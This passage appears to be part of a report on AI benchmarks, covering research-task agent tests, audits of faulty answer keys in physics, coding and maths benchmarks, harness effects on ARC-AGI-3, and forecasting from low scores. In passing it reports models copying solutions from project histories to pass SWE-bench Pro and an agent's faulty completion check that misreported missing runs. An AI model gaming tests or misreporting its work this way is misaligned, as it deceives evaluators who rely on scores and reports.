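None of these tests shows which part of a project is hardest for an agent. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) investigates this by giving agents the same 60 research tasks, across 11 fields, with different amounts of help. The data, required outputs and scoring stay the same.

One task is to predict how a two-dimensional system will change over time. With full guidance, the agent gets the governing equation, the numerical scheme and the steps for solving it. In a second version, it gets only the type of equation and suitable numerical approaches. In a third, it gets only the observed data and the goal. A final version adds plausible but irrelevant information.

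| Agent's model | Full procedure | Method only | Goal and data only | Irrelevant information added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 configurations | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 | 26.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest effort | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 | 50.41 |
| Claude Opus 5 (one run) | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 | 42.39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.05 | 35.45 | 33.09 | 35.01 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.79 | 35.24 | 27.78 | 29.57 |

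Agents lost about 22 points on average when they no longer had the detailed procedure, and only 2.5 more when they no longer knew the method. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to turn a method into a complete procedure, and that choosing the method is not the main difficulty. This fits the shadow evaluations, where the agents started with reasonable ideas but followed through poorly.

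Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which compares an agent's output with fixed criteria and reference results. A detailed procedure may specify choices that affect the exact answer, such as how to treat missing values. Without the procedure, a competent scientist who made a different choice could lose points too. Expert reviewers checked the tasks for such problems, but comparing human scientists' scores with and without the procedure would be a better test.

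Scores also depend heavily on reasoning effort. Without guidance on method, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.86 at its second-highest reported effort setting and 51.60 at its highest. That gain of almost 11 points is four times the average drop in score from not knowing the method.

The tasks come from existing scientific sources, so a model's training data may include material about some of them. Contamination is unlikely to have caused the drop, since the tasks are the same at every level. If anything, it would make the drop smaller, because a model that has memorized how the original researchers proceeded depends less on instructions.

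### Engineering and judgment

Agents do much better when a program scores their work as they go. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) deletes the main contribution from the code of each of 48 published computer science papers and asks an agent to write something that beats the original. The agent can submit a change at any time and get back a score on development tests, while separate hidden tests decide the final result. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its runs, but it produced no acceptable paper in 15 attempts for the national-laboratory scientists.

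The two results are not directly comparable. A FrontierCS 2 task has one main requirement, and a model may have seen the original code in training, whereas the laboratory papers had to pass about 80 items. Still, the difference is consistent with the logs. An agent that gets a score after every change doesn't need to decide whether its work is good enough. Claude Fable 5's faulty completion check would have been harmless if an independent program had counted the missing runs.

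The agents in the shadow evaluations received detailed criticism but used it poorly, so more feedback alone would not have made them succeed. A score shows an agent whether its last change helped, but responding to a reviewer who says that the data cannot support the conclusion means discarding days of work. Neither agent did this, although both had the tools to start over, including helpers with no information about the failed attempts.

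In both of the larger studies of complete projects, agents reliably got complicated experiments to run. They were much worse at noticing that an experiment did not answer the question, that their paper didn't match what they had done, or that they had plenty of time to try again. The two studies, one by Welleck and the other by Kirgis and colleagues, found nearly the same failures with different tasks, models and graders, which is better evidence than either study alone.

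It is less clear how much this holds back AI research as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If agents did half the work a hundred times faster and people did the other half at their usual pace, the project would finish only about twice as fast. If agents could do 90% of the work, it would finish about nine times as fast.

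Both calculations assume that people continue to supply the judgment. The shadow evaluations removed people almost entirely, so they can't show how much a researcher could achieve by reading an agent's results once a day and telling it when to start over. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect rapid progress on problems with a measurable score, such as making AI systems faster and more efficient, but they doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress.

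## Audits of the tests and their answer keys

The scientists who judged the agents' papers could explain their verdicts. Most benchmarks instead use an answer key, and errors in the key limit how high any model can score.

### The error ceiling

If a share e of a test's questions reject every correct answer, a perfect solver scores 1 − e, so the ceiling is 80% when 20% of the questions have this fault. A model that can solve a share a of the questions scores about a × (1 − e), provided it never matches a wrong key.

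The same faults matter more as models improve. If 10% of the items are faulty, a model that can solve 30% of the questions scores 27%. Out of every 100 questions it fails 73, and the faulty items account for 10 of those failures, or 14%. A model that can solve 95% scores 85.5%, and the same items account for 10 of its 14.5 failures, or 69%. In general:

share of failures due to faulty items = e / (1 − a(1 − e))

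An auditor who examines only the questions that a strong model got wrong will find many faults even in a fairly good test. This is an efficient way to find errors, but the share of faulty questions among those the model missed is much higher than the share in the whole test.

Testers can estimate the ceiling before any model reaches it. A blog post hosted by NYU suggests using the rate at which experts agreed on the answers, which was 74% for the science test GPQA. The real ceiling is probably higher, since an expert can mistakenly disagree with a correct key.

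### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, published in September 2026 by a team mostly at Yale, audits six physics benchmarks. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on existing exercises and examinations. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics); CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; and CritPt, which covers most frontier areas of physics.

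For every benchmark except CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the team audited only failures. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions and kept the 250 that the original graders marked wrong on every attempt. Physics PhD students then read each question, the reference answer, the model's answer and an AI's preliminary review. They blamed the question or its key in 143 cases, the grader in 95, and the model in 12.

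Some of the faults are easy to see. PHYBench's grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The answer to an HLE-Physics question is a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ, which cannot be negative, but the key gave −√2 instead of 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question about an electron's time of flight includes no distance or timing data.

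Two of the students independently reviewed 196 of the questions and gave different verdicts on 56, which a third review then settled. In most of these disputes, the reviewers disagreed about whether the question or the grader was at fault, and neither blamed the model. In the other 22, only one of the two reviewers blamed the model.

Specialists reviewed questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt regardless of how the model had done on them, and repaired faulty ones where possible. One CritPt question required the energy of a system of quantum spins but didn't specify which of two common conventions applied, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. The specialist added the missing formula and kept the question.

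The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over repeated attempts. The last column gives the highest score that removing questions alone could have produced, calculated by assuming that the model had failed every question the auditors removed.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score | Highest score from removal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 30% |
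| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 18% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 82% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 62% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 42% |

On UGPhysics and HLE-Physics, removing questions could explain the whole rise, so the corrected scores depend on whether the students were right that those questions were faulty. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the rise must come from better grading. The comparison is cleanest on CMT-Benchmark, because the specialists repaired 29 of its 30 faulty questions, removed the other, and used the same grader before and after. Adding a missing condition could make a question a little easier, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 26 points.

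The faults affected comparisons between models in different ways. On CritPt, the six models the team tested kept the same order after the correction, but GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 9 points to 21. This is to be expected if a faulty test rejects a similar share of every model's correct answers. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had been 20 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, and after the correction they were level. PHYBench's program compares the form of two formulas, so a model could lose many points by writing its algebra differently from the key.

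### Why 87.5% and 32.29% are not comparable

The CritPt result is the most striking because the original score counted toward Artificial Analysis's widely cited index. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 32.29% on all 70 challenges. After the audit, the model averaged 87.50% on 54 challenges.

The 55-point difference can't all be attributed to faulty questions, because other things changed too. The team left out 14 challenges for which it had no suitable specialists and two more that nobody could repair, and it reworded 19. The official solutions are private, so the reviewers wrote their own, and a different grader compared the model's answers with them. The model also worked in OpenAI's Codex harness with tools, which may have helped it.

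The choice of questions can explain only a small part of the difference. On the 56 audited challenges in their original wording, the model averaged 82.59% under the team's procedure. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, twice the reported figure. Most of the gap must therefore come from the answer key, the grading or the harness. Outsiders cannot separate these causes because CritPt's testing service returns only a total score.

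The new answer key could also contain errors. Each CritPt challenge had a single reviewer, who could use AI tools but was responsible for checking the result. If a reviewer accepted an AI tool's mistake and GPT-5.6 Sol made the same one, the model would get credit for a wrong answer. Such errors are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because a separate audit by Anthropic produced a similar score with a different model and judge. According to the physics paper, Anthropic obtained expert corrections to 31 CritPt problem statements, and Claude Fable 5.1 then averaged 88.4%, though Anthropic has an interest in high scores.

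The reported 32.29% is therefore almost certainly much too low as a measure of how well the model solves such problems. But the 87.5% score covers only 54 checked and partly rewritten challenges, and nobody has measured a corrected score for all 70.

### Closed questions and open physics

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* warns against treating the corrected scores as evidence that models can carry out research from start to finish. Its team gave several open problems in theoretical physics to GPT-based harnesses of the kind that had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics. The agents fully solved none of the problems and made considerably less progress than in mathematics. The trial was informal, so it is weaker evidence than the audit, but it is consistent with agents' poor results on complete research projects.

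The questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still got wrong suggest one reason. On 45 of the 462 retained questions, it gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. In one, it correctly worked out three numbers (48, 16 and 128) but then added their reciprocals, when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. In another, about a projectile that explodes in the air, it applied a rule about the center of mass to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments could land at different times.

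The model often recalled the relevant physics but didn't check whether a rule applied or whether it had answered the question. An answer key exposes such a mistake immediately, but a research project has no key, so the mistake can spread through weeks of later work.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report and a codebase, then runs tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI made it in 2024 from an older benchmark. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In an early review, Epoch AI called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low," and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed."

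The change followed an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the problems had serious faults.

The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the bug report. In one case, the tests load a function called get_annotation, so a working fix fails if it gives the function another name. Another 18.8% of the audited problems had tests for features beyond the stated task. One bug report describes a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests also check the fixes for two others.

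The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If the tests for all 82 rejected every correct solution, the highest score possible without cheating would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining 19.1 points may therefore have been impossible to earn honestly.

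Models could still pass some faulty problems if they remembered details the problem left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the bug report didn't mention, along with the software version that introduced it. A programmer who knew that software well might have remembered this too, so it doesn't prove that the model had trained on the test.

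OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced exact details of some problems or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the problem's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the problems in training. But OpenAI published only selected examples, without a count, so readers can't estimate how many points contamination added to the models' scores.

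OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken.

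The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, above the 70% ceiling that one might calculate from this estimate. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the best model must have passed at least 56 of them. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, and a model may guess or remember what an overly strict test requires. The correct input to the ceiling formula is the share of items that reject correct answers, which can be much smaller than the share with any fault.

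An independent audit gives an estimate closer to the one the formula requires. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 15–24% of the whole set is unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly narrow tests. That would put the highest achievable score between 76% and 85%, which is compatible with the best score. The post's author told the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

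OpenAI ran both of the larger audits, and a developer has reason to declare a test broken when its models stop improving on it. OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified problems to audit by looking at where its own model failed, so it was more likely to find faults that lowered its models' scores than faults that raised them. But it had created SWE-bench Verified and promoted SWE-bench Pro, so it was also admitting its own mistakes. The LessWrong audit supports the finding of widespread faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

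Grading can also be too lenient across a whole benchmark. The research group METR paid four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers would have refused to merge many of these fixes. The review covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and a maintainer may reject working code for its style. Still, correcting only the tests that are too strict would make models look better at software engineering than they are.

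### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is private, so Epoch AI had to find the errors itself, and at first it greatly underestimated how many there were. When it published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. It concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time.

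Some errors then surfaced one at a time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections to the hardest problems in January 2026, one to the grading and one to a problem statement. Epoch AI also corrected one of the few public problems, which several models had been answering correctly as written.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review followed, and the corrected version came out on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes the changes.

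| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original set, four times the share that Epoch AI had allowed for. When Epoch AI made its earlier estimate, models had already solved 57% of the problems. If every faulty problem had been impossible to pass, only 58% would have been solvable, leaving models almost nothing more to solve. Some of the faulty problems were surely passable, but errors probably accounted for a good part of the 20% that had seemed out of reach.

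Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical and reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a digital agency's blog post, puts the older GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after. If those figures are right, the old score understated the model's performance on these problems by about half.

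Epoch AI removed only 12 problems, so the removals cannot explain much of such a large rise. Scores on a hidden test can be wrong by tens of points even when experts wrote and reviewed the test.

### Secrecy and the value of a low score

Making a test public doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit, about as long as FrontierMath's errors lasted. But the LessWrong audit could cover all of SWE-bench Pro without anyone's permission. The physicists who wanted to check CritPt had to solve 56 research-level problems themselves, and they still can't tell which of its official answers are wrong.

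A low score on a hidden test that nobody independent has audited is therefore weak evidence of a model's limits, because a forecaster can't tell how far the score understates the model's ability. Suppose a model scores 30%. If the test is sound, the model can solve 30% of the questions. If correct answers are marked wrong on 42% of the questions, it can solve about 52%. If the score understates ability as much as the original CritPt score apparently did, it can solve about 80%.

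High scores are less affected by correct answers being marked wrong. If a model scores 90% on questions it has never seen, it can solve most of them, and at most about 10% of its answers could be correct but marked wrong. The main risk with a high score is lenient grading.

### Finding errors without giving the test away

The simplest check is to hire a second solver, as was done for GSM1k. Checking every research-level question this way would be expensive, but a random sample is still useful. If second solvers work through 50 questions and find five wrong answer keys, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 8 percentage points. The sample has to include questions that models answered correctly, or it will miss weak tests and wrong keys that models happened to match.

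The second solver should reach an answer before seeing anyone else's. OpenAI's engineers judged each SWE-bench Pro task from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. The students in the physics audit saw the model's answer and an AI review alongside the question, which may have made them too quick to agree with the model. AI reviewers are good at finding suspicious items, but people should decide which of those items are wrong.

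Referee reports can replace the answer key, and a referee can recognize a correct proof that looks nothing like the author's. Scientific American reports that First Proof paid its expert graders, who met at Harvard for two days of intensive review. Paying referees works for ten problems but would be hard to afford for FrontierMath's 338.

Publishing the questions after use, as Cruz and Aji propose, would also let testers correct old scores. If the questions must stay secret, outside experts with confidential access should also see the model's answers and the verdict on each question. With that information, the physics team could have worked out how much of the CritPt gap came from the grader.

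### When corrections raise scores too far

Auditors can also make a test too easy by removing valid hard questions. Reviewers are most likely to misunderstand the hardest questions, and removing a question takes much less work than solving it.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a test's 80 ordinary questions and 10% of its 20 very hard ones, for a score of 66%. If reviewers wrongly discard half of the hard questions as ambiguous, the score rises to 72%, although the model has not improved and no answer key has changed.

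The correction of HLE-Physics carries this risk. The students judged 86 of its 202 questions (43%) to be faulty, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all 86. An earlier close review of 99 physics questions from the same exam found a wrong or impossible answer in only 16. The two reviews chose their questions differently, and the students also counted ambiguous wording as a fault, so both figures could be right. But if 20 of the 86 questions were sound and the model still failed them, its corrected score would be 67% instead of 79%.

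Repairing a question avoids most of this problem, as with CMT-Benchmark. When repair is impossible, auditors can publish a second score that counts every removed question as a failure. On HLE-Physics that score would be 45%, and readers could see from the range of 45% to 79% how much the result depends on the reviewers' judgment.

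## What a low blind score says about future capability

A blind score with a sound answer key estimates how well a model now does on problems its developer has not seen. Forecasters also need to know how fast successive models improve, and one score doesn't measure that. A model that scores 10% may belong to a series that climbed from 9% in a year or from zero in a month. Measuring the rate of improvement requires testing at least two generations of models on comparable problems under the same conditions.

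A change in the test can look like a change in the models. When Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index further toward private tests in October 2026, the scores of Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. The models had not changed. The new scores may be better estimates of their level, but plotting the old and new scores as one line would falsely show Chinese AI getting worse. To measure a trend, forecasters also need the older models' scores on the new version.

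Scores can also be low but rising quickly. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, reports 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0% for Astra on the company's internal set of software flaws from the summer of 2026. Another account puts Sol at 11.5%, but the improvement is large by either figure.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI agent in a simple two-dimensional game without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so a score of 50% does not mean it solved half the games.

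When scores are near zero, a small revision can double a score and change which model leads. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced its test in March. Noqta, a company blog, lists the scores as first reported, with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the lead at 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The paper's April revision put Opus 4.6 first among frontier models, at 0.50%.

| When reported (2026) | Model | Score on ARC Prize's common harness |
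|---|---|---|
| March, revised in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| by July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A straight line through the scores of the two earlier Claude models would have put a score of 60% many years away. The scores jumped instead, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests why. A frontier model generally plays a game about as efficiently as a person once it understands how the game works, but it gets almost nowhere before then. A model that has worked out most of the rules may therefore score little better than one that has worked out none.

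Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day, and the difference comes from the harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning and uses compaction, summarizing a long history so the model can continue from the summary. The better memory also lowered the cost from about $26,000 to about $19,000.

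Higher reasoning effort partly made up for the lost memory. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none.

OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company kept the model's reasoning and turned on compaction. The official harness had been discarding the reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest moves when the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol looked slow and confused in the logs, and much of the confusion came from having to work out the game again at each turn.

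Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers have complained that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimization. That seems too harsh for ARC-AGI-3, because OpenAI uses both settings in its ordinary products and neither contains hints about the games. But rival models can't use OpenAI's adapter, so Astra's 99.9% isn't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's launch table puts the two scores in the same row, with only a footnote about the harness.

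The 62.7% is the right score to compare with earlier ones when measuring the trend, because ARC Prize obtained them all through the same kind of interface. The 99.9% is a better estimate of what Astra can do in these games when used as intended. That higher score also means that the near-zero scores in March probably underestimated what those models could do, although nobody has rerun the models with better memory.

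Some of the rise may come from practice on this kind of game. ARC Prize published 25 games, and developers could study them or build similar ones. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a custom harness called Tycho that scored 100% on the public games on July 29 for $2,986, when the best common-harness score was about 30%. The exact puzzles in the hidden games stayed secret, but after a few months their format was no longer new. ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

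### FrontierMath Tier 4 and some slower tests

Scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems also rose sharply. When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score on its 50 problems was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems. OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%.

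Epoch AI corrected the test's answer key in between, so the rise from 5% to 97.6% reflects both that correction and better models. GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the new one, according to Digital Applied, and that difference comes from the correction. Better models account for the rises from 5% to about 35% on the old version and from 72.5% to 97.6% on the new one.

Adding up percentage points would be misleading here because the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. Forecasters often convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share solved divided by the share failed, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On that scale the whole rise is 6.6 units and the correction accounts for about 1.6, so about three quarters of the apparent progress remains. This estimate is rough because it depends on an agency's blog post for GPT-5.5 and on the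 difference between one missed problem and two for Astra.

OpenAI's access to many of the problems can't explain the final score either. At 97.6%, Astra missed about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the problems Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI.

On ARC-AGI-2, the best verified commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025, as ARC Prize reported at the time, and OpenAI gives Astra 95.0%. With three such cases it is tempting to treat every low score as temporary. But the tests that people remember are often the ones that models beat quickly, and OpenAI's own table contains others that hardly moved between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra:

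| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench Pro | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| MedChemBench (internal) | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The starting score did not predict how quickly scores improved. A large gain followed a score of 22%, but only a small gain followed a score of 32%. Faulty questions could be holding some of these scores down, or progress in biology and chemistry may be slower than in computing.

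### What ten First Proof problems can show

First Proof repeats roughly the same blind exam, so it should be a good source for estimating the rate of progress. Its weakness is that each batch has only ten problems.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a small sample. If a system solves a share p of n problems, the interval runs between the two values of:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

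For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The calculation treats the ten problems as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones and gives a range for the share of that pool the system could solve.

| Problems solved out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6–51% |
| 5 | 24–76% |
| 7 | 40–89% |
| 9 | 60–98% |

Two correct proofs in February could thus have come from a system able to solve half of such problems, and seven in October from one able to solve 40%. These readings are extreme, and the models almost certainly improved, but the intervals are far too wide to show by how much.

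The forecaster also has to decide which systems' scores to compare across batches. They could use either public models given a single query or the best system in each batch. For February, the best score could be the two proofs from public models or the five that OpenAI claimed its internal model produced with help from staff.

| Series | February | June | October | Log-odds gain, February to June | Log-odds gain, June to October |
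|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single queries to public models | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Best system that the organizers counted | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Best system, with OpenAI's own February claim | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0.41 | 1.79 |

Progress slows in the first series, holds steady in the second and speeds up in the third. The second series forms an exactly straight line because the odds of success multiply by six each time (from 1:4 to 3:2 to 9:1), but this is a coincidence of small counts. If the referees had rejected one more of ProofCouncil's proofs in October, the line would not have been straight.

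Suppose a forecaster estimates when a system will solve 95% of such problems by extending the change from June to October. OpenAI's directly entered model rose from 5 to 7, a gain of about 0.21 log-odds units a month, and at that rate would reach 95% in about ten more months. The best system rose from 6 to 9, or 0.45 units a month, and would need less than two. First Proof's later announcement implies that ProofCouncil's June score was 7, which would lower the 0.45 rate to 0.34.

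Chance makes these dates even less reliable. The gain of 0.85 units for OpenAI's model has a margin of error of about ±1.8 units, using the usual approximation. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no progress to progress three times as fast.

More proofs per batch would shrink that margin, but a different problem would remain. The three batches have no problems in common, so every change in score is the sum of two things:

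change in score = improvement of the systems + change in difficulty of the problems

Nobody knows how much the difficulty changed from each of the three batches to the next. If October's problems were easy enough for June's model to solve seven, OpenAI's model did not improve. If they were much harder, its score understates the improvement. No line fitted to the three points can show how much the model improved.

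Running the older model on the newer problems could show how it compares with newer models on the same problems. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro finished training before October, so it hasn't seen the October problems, even though their solutions are now public. The test would work only if the tester turns off web search and OpenAI still offers the same model. Generating the attempts is cheap, and most of the cost would be paying referees to grade ten more proofs, preferably mixed with proofs from newer models so that the referees can't tell which model wrote which.

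The best systems will also soon score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A perfect score for ProofCouncil in January 2027 would have an interval of 72–100%, which overlaps almost entirely with the interval for a score of nine. The organizers could choose harder problems, but the trend would then be harder to read unless older systems also took the new test.

### The track record of forecasters

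How reassuring low scores on new tests are depends partly on how well people have predicted AI progress before. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed predictions from its panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records. It concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

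ARC Prize made a similar mistake about its own test. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, it expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems could solve. Six months later, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The people who made this prediction had studied the weaknesses of AI reasoning for years, and their reasoning was plausible because brute-force methods do need far more exploration.

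Long-range forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues compare two large surveys of AI researchers, conducted a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

Such revisions don't prove the earlier forecasts wrong, because the events haven't happened and the new dates may be wrong too. The wording of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the first revision. The 69-year gap between the two later medians is also hard to explain, since a machine better than people at every task could presumably do their jobs. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Benchmark forecasts resolve within months, but a good record on them may not carry over to predictions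 about research.

The collaborators made predictions before the shadow evaluations, which provide a small test closer to research. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, the part that most resembles a benchmark, and roughly right about the rest.

### Missing judgment or a temporary low score

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents' recent successes came on tasks where success is easy to verify. Open-ended research also requires judgment about which ideas to pursue or abandon, and a model can saturate a closed test without it. They therefore regard the rejected papers as a first measurement of an ability that the high scores never covered, rather than as an early point on the curve seen in existing benchmarks.

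They say it is not yet clear whether open-ended research is on the critical path to AI systems that improve themselves. They also expect that other bottlenecks may appear once this one is gone, since some become visible only when they start to limit progress. For example, few people worried about powering data centers before companies began to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

The opposing argument is based on the record of tests such as ARC-AGI-3. There too, frontier models scored near zero, their failures looked like a missing ability, and people explained why that ability would be hard to acquire. If experts have repeatedly underestimated progress, a forecaster should expect the next low score, including one on open-ended research, to rise sooner than seems likely.

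The weak point in this argument is that the benchmarks it uses for comparison, FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, are all scored automatically. A developer can generate thousands of similar tasks, reward a model for success and see within hours whether a change helped. An expert needs days to judge a research paper and may be wrong, and it can take years to learn whether a line of work was worth pursuing. The past record is a good guide only if companies find a way to train judgment, or if judgment improves as a side effect of training on tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say more targeted training might remove the present limits.

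Their own position also has a weak point, because it relies on the logs of failed runs. A reader objected in a comment under their essay that keeping track of time, deciding when to stop exploring and judging whether work is good enough may depend more on the harness than on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's logs on ARC-AGI-3 were misleading for this reason, as OpenAI found when it restored the model's memory. The same fault probably can't explain Sol's failure in the shadow evaluation, because Sol ran there in Codex, which OpenAI says retains reasoning and uses compaction. Its experiments were still too small to answer the question.

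More papers would help most. Two are too few to distinguish an agent that succeeds 10% of the time from one that succeeds 40% of the time. With 20, treating five or more acceptances as evidence for the higher rate would work fairly well. An agent with a 10% success rate would reach five only about 4% of the time, and one with a 40% rate would fall short about 5% of the time. At the original budget of $3,000 per paper, the model use would cost $60,000. Finding 20 unpublished papers and willing experts would be harder.

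Repeating such a test with each generation of models would help show which view is right. If scores on closed tasks keep rising while experts keep rejecting the papers for the same reasons, Kapoor and Narayanan's view gains support. If acceptances rise soon after each new model, without any special training for research, the low score of mid-2026 was probably an early point on the usual curve of improvement. Each round should include an agent from the previous one, so that an easier set of papers doesn't look like progress. Both camps should also write down their predictions first.

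A third possible outcome, more awkward for both sides, is that agents keep failing as independent researchers while human researchers who use them work several times faster. Detecting this would require comparing the output of research teams with and without agents.

### Replacing a published score in a forecast

Suppose a forecaster who has been using a public test now gets a blind score. The numbers here are invented. On the public test, the best model's score rose from 30% to 60% in a year, and the forecaster expects a certain kind of research assistance to become practical at 80%. In log-odds, the score rose by 1.25 and has 0.98 to go, so at the same rate it would reach 80% in about nine months.

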